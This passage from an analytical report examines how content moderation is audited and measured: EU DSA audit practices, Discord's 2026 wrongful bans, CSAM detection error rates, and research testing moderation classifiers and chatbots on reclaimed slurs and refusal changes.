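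The auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, including duties to explain removals to users and to handle their complaints properly, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Neither auditor skipped Article 15 on these grounds. EY argued that it could not gather enough evidence to form an opinion because the Commission might have contrary evidence.

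Some audit reports give the public no auditor's opinion on the duties that a regulator has most reason to doubt. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that an industry group to which EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong had recommended this practice. Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that permits the practice, and notes that EY praised Meta for cooperating fully.

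### How auditors tested AI systems

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. Two of the researchers read each report in full. The team then recorded what methods and evidence the auditors cited for three duties that involve AI systems:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
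|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Stated that YouTube told minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users give | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
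| Target no ads by sensitive data, such as health | Found that advertisers could not select such data | Pointed to advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

None of these duties concerns the accuracy of content moderation, but telling minors from adults is also a classification task. EY's statement about YouTube has the same gaps as Article 15. In the public report, EY gave no error rate and did not explain how it had validated the system, so readers cannot tell what it meant by "reasonable accuracy".

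Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence. YouTube and Meta received positive ones, although their systems were about as hard to verify. An auditor that discloses weak evidence can therefore make its client look worse than a competitor whose auditor does not disclose it.

The study's researchers could read only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may describe tests in more detail. The four reports come from only two firms and don't include FTI's unusually critical report on X.

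Solarova and colleagues propose strengthening the audits with simulated users. In their example, accounts that differ only in age browse a platform for 20 days, and the auditor counts how many ads match each account's interests. If minors do not see significantly fewer such ads than adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors. That rule needs changing, because an auditor who used too few accounts would often find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that a platform that obeyed the law was breaking it. For content moderation, an auditor can more simply ask the platform for a sample of real decisions.

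KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, reports that audit outcomes are steadily improving, though content moderation and transparency reporting remain challenging. Because the auditors have no common tests, the improvement could come from better compliance or more lenient audits.

### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights and civic discourse. Unlike the accounting firms, FTI Consulting still gave opinions on these duties. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only FTI gave negative opinions on those duties.

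According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effect of its content moderation, recommendations, advertising and use of data on these risks. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It counted this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether the policy created risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, in late 2025, X hired BDO, another member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. FTI had criticized how X assesses the risks of its content moderation, but BDO gave no verdict on this, so a reader cannot tell from the second audit whether X had fixed anything.

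Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds. Albert infers that X chose a firm it could expect to withhold its opinion. The sequence of events fits this motive but does not prove it, and some other EU laws require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. Even if X had chosen BDO for unrelated reasons, the practice of skipping duties under investigation would have mattered, because a long investigation can keep a duty out of several yearly audits. Two years after the proceedings began, the Commission had fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules but had not ruled on its risk duties.

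### Payment and method

The auditors have a reasonable defence. An audit compares a company's conduct with criteria, and many of the Act's duties have none. For example, nobody has settled what counts as a sufficient assessment of risks to civic discourse, and an accounting firm that invented its own standard would be taking on a court's role.

The Commission's 2024 rules for the audits also partly support a focus on process. As Holznagel describes them, auditors must base their criteria on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. The rules require tests of algorithms only where the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after other checks.

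Holznagel answers that these rules cannot override the Act, which requires auditors to assess compliance with the law rather than with a platform's reading of it. The rules on testing set a minimum that auditors may always exceed, and a Commission investigation ought to count as a reason for doubt. FTI showed that auditors can choose workable criteria when it ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear enough and disclosed its benchmark. Holznagel concedes that auditors who interpret the law themselves will sometimes disagree, but sees an advantage in having several interpretations to compare.

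The defence is strong for risk assessments but much weaker for error rates, where the platform's own content policy provides the criterion and the template specifies the measures. The auditor would still have to choose the sample and the people who label it, but it could disclose those choices, as FTI disclosed its benchmark.

Critics also object that platforms choose and pay their auditors, which is a separate problem from the lack of method. Payment by the platform does not rule out a critical report, since X paid for FTI's audit and FTI still criticised X. But a platform can replace a critical auditor, and other auditors will notice if it does.

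Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. Either might make auditors more independent, but a publicly funded auditor that tested one submission and labelled no removals still could not estimate error rates. Requiring auditors to label a random sample of decisions would help even if platforms kept paying for the audits. The auditor would have to publish the estimated error rate, and the Commission or the next auditor could check it by drawing another sample from the same decisions.

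## Discord's wrongful bans and the checking of child abuse detection

An auditor who samples a platform's decisions must choose which decisions to sample. That choice would have mattered in 2026 at Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, because Discord banned people whom its reviewers had cleared. A sample of the reviewers' decisions could have looked fine, while a sample of the bans could have included those people.

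### Cleared but still banned

Between May and early July, Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images. It explained the failure in a statement on X, which the forum user donn reproduced in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. Discord's systems compare uploads with "known harmful material". Harmless images sometimes match by mistake, so a match should only pause the user's uploads until a staff member has reviewed it. A bug turned the pause into a ban and kept the ban in place even after staff cleared the account.

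If Discord's account is right, human reviewers did check the images and made the right decision, but it had no effect. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), a machine-written summary, instead describes the images as "bypassing human review". Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft screenshot deserved a ban, and by Discord's account no reviewer did.

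Discord could have found the fault without opening any images, by checking whether accounts that staff had cleared were still banned. It presumably had records of both. By July about 8,200 cleared accounts were still banned, an increase of roughly 130 a day if the bug dates from the start of May. Testing the matching software or the reviewers' judgment would not have revealed the fault.

*Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Discord noticed the problem only after about 200 more bans in a single weekend, over pictures of grids such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* reports that Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed only those 200 bans to grids and the other 8,000 or so to "other benign images". Many headlines nonetheless blamed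 grids for all the bans. The grid bans were probably easier to notice because the banned users could see what their pictures had in common.

One user said Discord permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot. Some banned Meta users also say they were falsely accused of the same offense. Discord did not say in its statement how many of the 8,400 banned accounts faced this accusation. The company says it has restored every account, but Windows Central notes that X users attached a correction disputing this.

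### Matching known images and judging new ones

Most detection of child sexual abuse material relies on a database of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. The database stores a *hash*, or numerical fingerprint, of each image instead of the image itself. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes how software typically makes a hash. It turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value for its brightness compared with its neighbours. To compare two images, the software measures the distance between their hashes. Each company sets its own threshold for how close the hashes must be to count as a match, according to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*. A looser threshold catches more cropped or filtered copies, but also more unrelated pictures.

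A simplified hash shows how much the threshold matters. Take 64 squares, each recorded only as brighter or darker than its neighbour, and let the distance be the number of squares on which two images differ. If unrelated images differed at random, like two series of coin tosses, the chance of a distance of t or less would be

P(t) = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,t)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to pick k squares out of 64. For a threshold of 5 this is about 1 in 2 trillion, and for a threshold of 10 about 1 in 100 million. But the software compares every upload with the whole database, and Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) put the main US one at over 6.3 million hashes. Against that many, a harmless upload would match something about once in 350,000 times at the first threshold and 6% of the time at the second.

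Real hashes hold more information than this, and real images are not random. Many pictures of grids shrink to nearly the same regular pattern, so a single database entry with that pattern could match many of them. That might explain the 200 bans that weekend, but Discord has not said what caused the false matches.

The most widely used matching tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) cites an estimate that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is at most 1 in 50 billion, but does not specify whether the rate is per image or per comparison with a single hash. If it is per image, 8,400 false matches would take at least 420 trillion uploads, or about two million from each of Discord's 200 million monthly users, so something less accurate must have flagged the pictures. If it is per comparison, 67 million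 uploads checked against 6.3 million hashes could be enough.

Either way, the figure covers only one kind of mistake. A match means an upload resembles something in the database. If somebody entered a harmless picture by mistake, every copy of it will match perfectly and every match will be a false positive. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission that analysts check database entries partly for this reason.

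Matching also cannot find an abuse image that nobody has already confirmed. To find new material, companies use classifiers, which learn from examples what abuse images tend to look like. Thorn, a US non-profit, makes one that scores how likely an image is to show abuse. Discord built its own from CLIP, an open-source model that links images with text, to look for new images that resemble known ones. The "similarity matching" in Discord's 2026 statement could refer to that tool or to ordinary hashes.

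The Commission repeats Thorn's figure of 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second number doesn't follow from the first. By the precision formula given earlier, both can be true only if at least 9% of the tested images show abuse. On a real service the share is usually far smaller. Microsoft identified about 2.7 items of abuse material per million it processed. In a million items with that share, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 and correctly flag at most three, so its precision would be below 0.3%. Even if Microsoft found only a tenth of the abuse material present, precision would stay below 3%. A company could reduce wrongful flags by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more abuse.

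### What a reviewer adds

Human review changes the outcome far more often for a classifier's flags than for hash matches. In 2024 Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items flagged by hash matching in the EU. Yubo, a social app for young people, looks for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Its moderators took no action on 13% of flagged cases. If the 4,484 cases it reported that year make up the other 87%, moderators spared about 670 users a false accusation.

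EU law similarly requires companies to have a person confirm new material and suspected grooming before reporting it, but does not expressly require this for every match with a known image, as Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains. Discord's descriptions of its own review process differ. In 2023 it said staff reviewed anything that was not an exact PhotoDNA match, and in 2026 it said they "always" reviewed flagged content before any action.

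A reviewer can also simply agree with the machine. If w is the share of flags that are wrong and d is the share of those wrong flags that reviewers approve, then

measured error rate = w(1 − d)

Google's 0.54% is the true error rate of its flags only if its reviewers never approve a wrong one. If they approve half of the wrong flags, the true rate is about 1.1%, and if they approve all of them, the measured rate is zero. Careless review therefore makes the software look more accurate than it is. An AI labeller that repeats a classifier's mistakes has the same effect on the classifier's measured accuracy.

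Discord's reviewers did not confirm every flag, since they cleared thousands of accounts. But the figure of 8,400 includes only people affected by the bug. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed a flag, the user would have stayed banned, and Discord would have counted the ban as correct.

Reviewers might become less attentive when agreeing with the software is nearly always right, as it was at Google, where they saw about 183 flagged items for every one they rejected. A company can test for this without exposing anyone to more abuse material by putting harmless images into the review queue, marking them as matches and counting how many the reviewers confirm. If reviewers correctly cleared 300 out of 300, the company could be 95% confident that they approve no more than about 1% of such images. The test images would have to be difficult, because almost anybody would clear an obviously harmless one,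 such as a picture of a chessboard.

According to Discord's 2023 description, when a reviewer confirms that a new image shows child abuse, Discord bans the user and reports the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that collects such reports. The image's hash also goes into the PhotoDNA database so that other platforms can detect it automatically. If the reviewer mislabeled the image, platforms using the database would repeat the error.

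### Five companies, three formulas

EU privacy rules restrict the scanning of private messages, but a temporary exemption lets companies search them voluntarily for child sexual abuse. In return, companies must report their false positives each year. The Commission's 2025 report gives the results for the five that did so:

| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) |
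| Yubo | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
| Meta | Items it restored, out of all items it acted on | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) |
| LinkedIn | Account bans reversed, out of appeals | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Microsoft | No rate, for lack of data | – | – |

LinkedIn reported its result as 0%, but nought divided by nought has no value. It had found only three images in two years.

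Google and Yubo counted mistakes that reviewers caught before the company confirmed a case, while Meta counted mistakes that it corrected after acting, usually because a user had complained. The Commission says the table reflects only the accuracy of the technology and leaves out human review, but that description does not fit Meta's method. Under Meta's formula, Yubo's error rate for 2024 would have been zero instead of 13%, because Yubo reinstated none of the 31 users who appealed.

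Meta's formula counts every removal as correct unless someone successfully challenges it, as TikTok's accuracy figure did. In 2023 users appealed about 254,500 of Meta's 3.6 million decisions and won 4.6% of those appeals. If Meta decided the appeals correctly, and wronged users were at least as likely to appeal as anyone else, the true error rate was between 0.32% and 4.6%. For 2024 the same reasoning gives 0.12% to 2.3%. Meta's error rate probably fell, but the ranges overlap.

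Google's error rate halved between 2023 and 2024, but the number of suspended accounts it reinstated rose from 10 to 19. Over the same period, the number of accounts it reported for abuse material fell from 635 to 503. A reinstatement doesn't always mean the label was wrong, since an owner might win an appeal by showing that someone had hacked the account. The Commission says it can't draw conclusions because companies gave too little information about their reasons.

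None of these figures covers false negatives, so a low error rate may only reflect a strict threshold. Each company also reported a single figure for all its tools combined, so nobody can see how any one tool balances false positives against false negatives.

The Commission concluded that the data were too poor to settle whether the scanning is proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it is not. Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against message scanning, argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that lawmakers should not make the exemption permanent on such evidence. Breyer has a point about error rates, because missing measurements don't show that errors are rare. The Commission's case for scanning also rests on other evidence, including the thousands of children whom the authorities identified in those years, though some countries' totals include victims found by means other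 than scanning.

### Who may look

Independent researchers generally cannot check a classifier for child sexual abuse material by collecting and labelling a sample, because possessing the material is a crime in most countries, even for that purpose. Appeals Centre Europe excludes it from its reviews. The people who can examine it are mainly companies' own reviewers, police officers and analysts at authorised hotlines, such as NCMEC in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom.

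When a hotline calculates how many of the reports it receives from a company show illegal material, it measures the combined precision of the company's software and reviewers. The rate doesn't include abuse the company missed or users it banned without filing a report. It also depends on national definitions, because an image can be illegal in one country and legal in another.

Police figures are an even worse measure of the error rate. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, or 19% as many. Kurier's *Nach gescheiterter Verlängerung* cites a newspaper report that about half of Germany's reports that year led to a criminal complaint. This gap is unlikely to mean that the companies' software is more than twice as accurate in Germany as in Denmark. Sweden told the Commission that several reports may concern the same user and be combined in one police file, and that some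 describe things that are not crimes under Swedish law. Police may also drop a case with a correctly labelled image because they cannot trace the sender. Austria received 21,830 reports in 2025 and has no statistics on how many led to a complaint.

Convictions are closer to proof, but the Commission could not link them to particular reports. A conviction may also come years after a report or rest on evidence that police found elsewhere.

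### Where the law stands

The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would continue voluntary action (The Star, *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse*, 2026). In July the EU restored the exemption until 3 April 2028. It now excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read (The Brussels Times, *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*).

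Negotiators are still arguing over a permanent law. In late November, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, while the Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. The Parliament's position would rule out the kinds of detection for which Yubo reported errors of 13% to 20%, but also the only kinds that can find abuse nobody has recorded before. Encryption may also be in dispute again. Germany's bar association warned in early December that a new proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council would drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

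*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* reports that the negotiators have made more progress on a planned EU centre against child sexual abuse, reaching agreements on it at their sixth round of political talks. Under the Commission's original proposal, an independent centre would verify the material that companies find. Such a centre could lawfully label a random sample of each company's flags, including flags its reviewers had rejected, by the same standard and publish comparable error rates. It could also ask each company how many users its reviewers had cleared and how many of those were still banned.

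## Outside researchers test classifiers on reclaimed slurs

Independent researchers generally cannot collect child abuse images, but they can collect posts containing slurs, label them and send them to a classifier. Labelling is the hard part because some of the people a slur targets have *reclaimed* it, meaning they use it among themselves to express pride or closeness. The same word can be an insult in one post and a greeting in another, and the text alone often doesn't show which. A classifier that labels a greeting as an insult silences the people hate speech rules are meant to protect.

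### Twenty-one annotators

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to label posts containing slurs against their own communities. There were 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here a slur for gay men). Nine people labelled the b-word posts, and six labelled each of the other two sets. They judged, among other things, whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming that the post's author also belonged to the community.

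They barely agreed on whether the slur was reclaimed. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what random labelling would produce, and researchers usually consider 0.8 high. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

Belonging to a community evidently doesn't determine how a person reads its slurs. One post joked about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, another as nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, seeing it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans.

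The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first imagining that the author belonged to the community and then that the author was an outsider. Chance and colleagues compared the share who wanted a post reported with its score from Perspective API, a widely used Google tool for rating hostile comments. For the n-word, the scores were closer to the annotators' answers when they imagined an outsider (an average difference of 0.14) than when they imagined a Black author (0.42). The tool receives only the text, so it gives a post the same score whoever wrote it.

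### Nine systems and a majority vote

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) turned these answers into reference labels by majority vote, with at least five annotators for each post. They then tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective API. They expected the general-purpose models to do better because they thought training for moderation makes a model less sensitive to context, but neither group consistently outperformed the other.

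About 59% of the posts had the label "reclaimed", so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

Because accuracy can flatter a classifier in this way, Chance and Chang also used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

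Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept the same overall proportions of answers but handed them out at random. Suppose that a model and the annotators label 100 posts as follows:

| | Annotators: reclaimed | Annotators: derogatory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: reclaimed | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Model: derogatory | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model and the annotators agree on 35 + 25 = 60 of the 100 posts. They would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A model that always answered "reclaimed" would also agree with the annotators on 60 posts, but its chance agreement would be 60% too, so its kappa would be 0.

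Over all 300 posts, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly all were negative, and the highest was Llama 3's, at 0.04.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, and its accuracy was 37%. Its makers designed it mainly to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot, and social media posts aren't requests, so Chance and Chang had to count its verdict "harmful request" as "derogatory", much as they did with LlamaGuard's "unsafe". The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on posts like these, but it is little evidence of how well WildGuard recognises harmful requests.

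The translation is fairer to LlamaGuard, whose output includes the rule a text was flagged under. That rule was nearly always the one against hate, which LlamaGuard's published policy defines as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. Reclaimed use of a slur doesn't normally demean or dehumanise people, yet LlamaGuard flagged reclaimed posts with the f-word and the n-word at high rates.

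The results for Omni-Moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, are harder to interpret. The service returns scores, but the study also reports labels and written reasons from it, obtained through an "integrated configuration". That text may have come from a general model such as GPT-4o, in which case the study compares fewer independent systems than it appears to.

### Adding definitions

A platform that found such results might try explaining reclaimed language to the model. Chance and Chang tried this with a second prompt that defined both uses. It brought the labels from GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation closer to the annotators', but most of the labels it changed for Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The researchers could not test LlamaGuard and WildGuard this way because they could not change those models' policies through the prompt.

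For ShieldGemma, which scores a text against a written policy, they added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. They measured the effect with F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ShieldGemma's F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This rise overstates how much its understanding improved, because the new sentence lowered its estimated probability of a violation for both kinds of post, by 0.13 on average for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two reductions were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the reduction was larger for derogatory posts. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, so flagging less of everything raised its score but also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

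A program can get a high F1 by never flagging anything. It would find every reclaimed post with a precision of 59%, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.59 × 1 / 1.59, or 0.74, which is higher than the improved ShieldGemma's. The averages are still consistent with some real learning about the f-word, which probably accounts for most of the difference between 0.13 and 0.06.

The definitions also changed the reasons the models gave for their answers. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "identity" and "camaraderie", dominated the reasons for labeling a post "reclaimed". "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic word in the reasons for calling an n-word post *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that the models discussed the definitions whichever answer they gave, instead of using them to tell the two uses apart.

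That may be right, but counting words can't establish it. A model could sensibly justify "derogatory" by writing that the slur "is not used in a reclamatory way", and a word count would miss the "not". The researchers noticed this problem with "positive", which ranked high in reasons for "derogatory" because the models were writing that they saw no positive intent. A change in vocabulary also doesn't show whether the reasons are faithful, meaning whether they reflect what produced the label.

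Each model also answered every question three times. Llama 3, WildChat and Gemma 2 gave essentially identical reasons each time, which shows that each model is consistent but doesn't amount to agreement between independent sources. High scores on the similarity measure are also easy to get, since reasons from different models averaged above 0.9 out of 1 even though the models often disagreed about the label.

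### What low agreement can mean

A classifier cannot match reference labels that would come out differently if other people supplied them. If k annotators have an agreement of alpha, the average answers of two such panels should correlate at about

k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

This gives 0.71 for the nine b-word annotators and 0.39 for the six f-word annotators. The n-word annotators' alpha was slightly negative, so there is no sign that a second panel would reproduce the first one's labels. The models agreed with the annotators most on the b-word and least on the n-word. We would expect that order from the annotators' own disagreement, even if the models classified all three slurs equally well.

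Chance and Chang acknowledge that the annotators disagreed, but also take the n-word results as a sign that moderation systems serve Black users worst. Perspective API's scores are better evidence for that view, because the tool rated every n-word post in the set at 0.40 or higher as an attack on identity, whatever the annotators thought of it. The near-zero kappas, by contrast, depend on a majority vote. With 100 posts per slur, they also have a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so a slightly negative kappa is indistinguishable from zero.

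The annotators and the models also had different instructions. The annotators were told to assume that a post's author belonged to the community. The first prompt left this out, so a model that treated the author as a probable outsider could reasonably classify a post as derogatory when the annotators called it reclaimed. The second prompt added both the assumption and the definitions, so any improvement could have come from either. Testing each addition separately would have shown which.

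### Newer models, same difficulty

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, and a newer model might do better. The closest test of one comes from a competition that Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. Nineteen teams built systems to find reclaimed terms in posts on LGBTQ+ topics. Five people labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance each group between LGBTQ+ people and others. The score is the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for the rest:

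| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotators' agreement (alpha) | Best score from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The best English system combined Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms. It did only modestly better than the organisers' baseline, a small older model that scored 0.58.

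Scores again rise with the annotators' agreement, but the Italian set also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from. A system could also do well in Italian by learning which word goes with which answer, like the classifier that recognised Enron emails. In the Italian test set, one altered spelling of a slur appeared only in reclaimed posts, and 451 of the 456 posts with the word "trans" were not reclaimed.

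The organisers expected information about authors to help, so in a second round they supplied each author's profile biography in Italian and Spanish. More than half of the systems that entered both rounds got worse, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Some teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover", which reveal nothing relevant. People rely heavily on who is speaking, but a platform may not be able to get this from a profile. Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess it because that would create surveillance tools.

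*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested more recent models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and found that they did not judge hate speech by a constant standard when only the identity in the material changed. None of these tests covers the most capable models of late 2026, so we don't yet know how well those models handle reclaimed slurs.

### Changing one word

Swapping a single feature is one of the most useful things an outsider can do, because if nothing else changes, the swap must have caused any consistent change in the answer. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* with AutoMod, the tool that filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They set up channels nobody else could see. One automated account sent messages, a second recorded the messages that appeared, and a third recorded the ones AutoMod blocked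 and the reason.

AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages at its strictest setting. The researchers took 110 of the messages it missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Blocking them was not a mistake in itself, because a slur makes a message worse. But the originals were hateful too, and the comparison shows that AutoMod missed them because they contained no slurs.

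Shukla and colleagues also tested whether AutoMod blocks harmless messages. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when somebody clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers had GPT-4o write educational and empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The results show that AutoMod often fails to follow the written policy, but they don't measure the share of harmless chat that Twitch blocks, because the researchers chose difficult phrases and an AI model wrote the sentences.

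Some messages neither appeared nor showed up as blocked. The researchers suspect that an earlier, undocumented filter removes certain slurs before AutoMod sees them. Outsiders can discover such a filter by accident but can't examine it. Twitch also kept banning the test accounts, probably because they looked fraudulent, so the team had to create 30 developer accounts.

Researchers can run similar tests on classifiers that companies sell to others. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries in 2024. These included pairs of texts that differed only in small details, such as the group they mentioned. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385. The services may have changed since then, a weakness of any single round of testing.

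### Asking the same thing every two weeks

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to detect changes in what chatbots refuse. They saved copies of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and, every two weeks, told chatbots to repeat each page. A refusal meant that the chatbot or a filter around it had treated the page as unacceptable. Because the saved text never changed, a lasting change in refusals had to come from the chatbot or its filter.

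Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI had not announced any of these changes. Texas was passing a law against abortion pills at the time, but Dai and colleagues say any link to it is speculation.

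These percentages are based on about ten pages per topic, so the increase for Israel may amount to four more refusals, and the increase for abortion on GPT-5 came from two pages. The researchers also tracked 52 categories on several systems, and with so many numbers a few will jump by chance.

To check, the researchers sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time, and it never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular rounds.

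The repeats show that the September refusals were not a fluke, but there are no matching repeats from August. A page that GPT-4.1 refuses three times out of four can still get through on a single attempt, so some of these pages might already have been borderline in August. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, which seems right given how many pages changed at the same time. Repeating a small, fixed part of the test many times in every round would make similar findings much more reliable.

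### Fewer questions

Testing this is often expensive, and some services limit outsiders to one query per second. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries by choosing them well. Their method estimates how much better a classifier ranks content about one group than content about another, measured as a difference in AUC.

After a first batch of queries, the method trains two imitations of the classifier. Both must roughly reproduce the answers so far, but one is trained to show the largest possible gap between the groups and the other the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. The method then queries the classifier on the texts where the imitations differ most, since those answers will rule out the most possibilities. It retrains the imitations with the new answers and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together.

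On comments from news sites, the method took 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for a conventional sample balanced between groups. Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately trained the classifier in that test to be biased, which made the gap large. On GPT-4.1-mini, which they had not altered and which judged people's professions from biographies, the method took 340 queries and the conventional sample took 1,748. The method reduces only the number of queries. It still needs a pool of about 50,000 texts for which somebody has already recorded the right answer and the group, and getting those answers is the main difficulty with reclaimed slurs.

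### What only real posts can show

Suppose a classifier flags 70% of derogatory posts and 40% of reclaimed ones. Researchers can measure both rates with test posts they choose, provided those posts resemble what people really write. They cannot tell from these tests alone what share of the classifier's flags on a platform are wrong, because that also depends on how common each kind of post is there. About 45% of the flags are wrong if 59% of the posts containing slurs are reclaimed, as in Chance and Chang's set, but only 6% are wrong if 10% of the posts are reclaimed.

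The existing datasets don't show how common reclaimed posts are. In the English part of MultiPRIDE, 9% of the posts were reclaimed. Its organisers searched for particular terms and then favoured posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow". Chance and colleagues picked posts that another classifier rated as either very toxic or not toxic. Both selection methods affect how many reclaimed posts a dataset contains and how easy they are to recognise.

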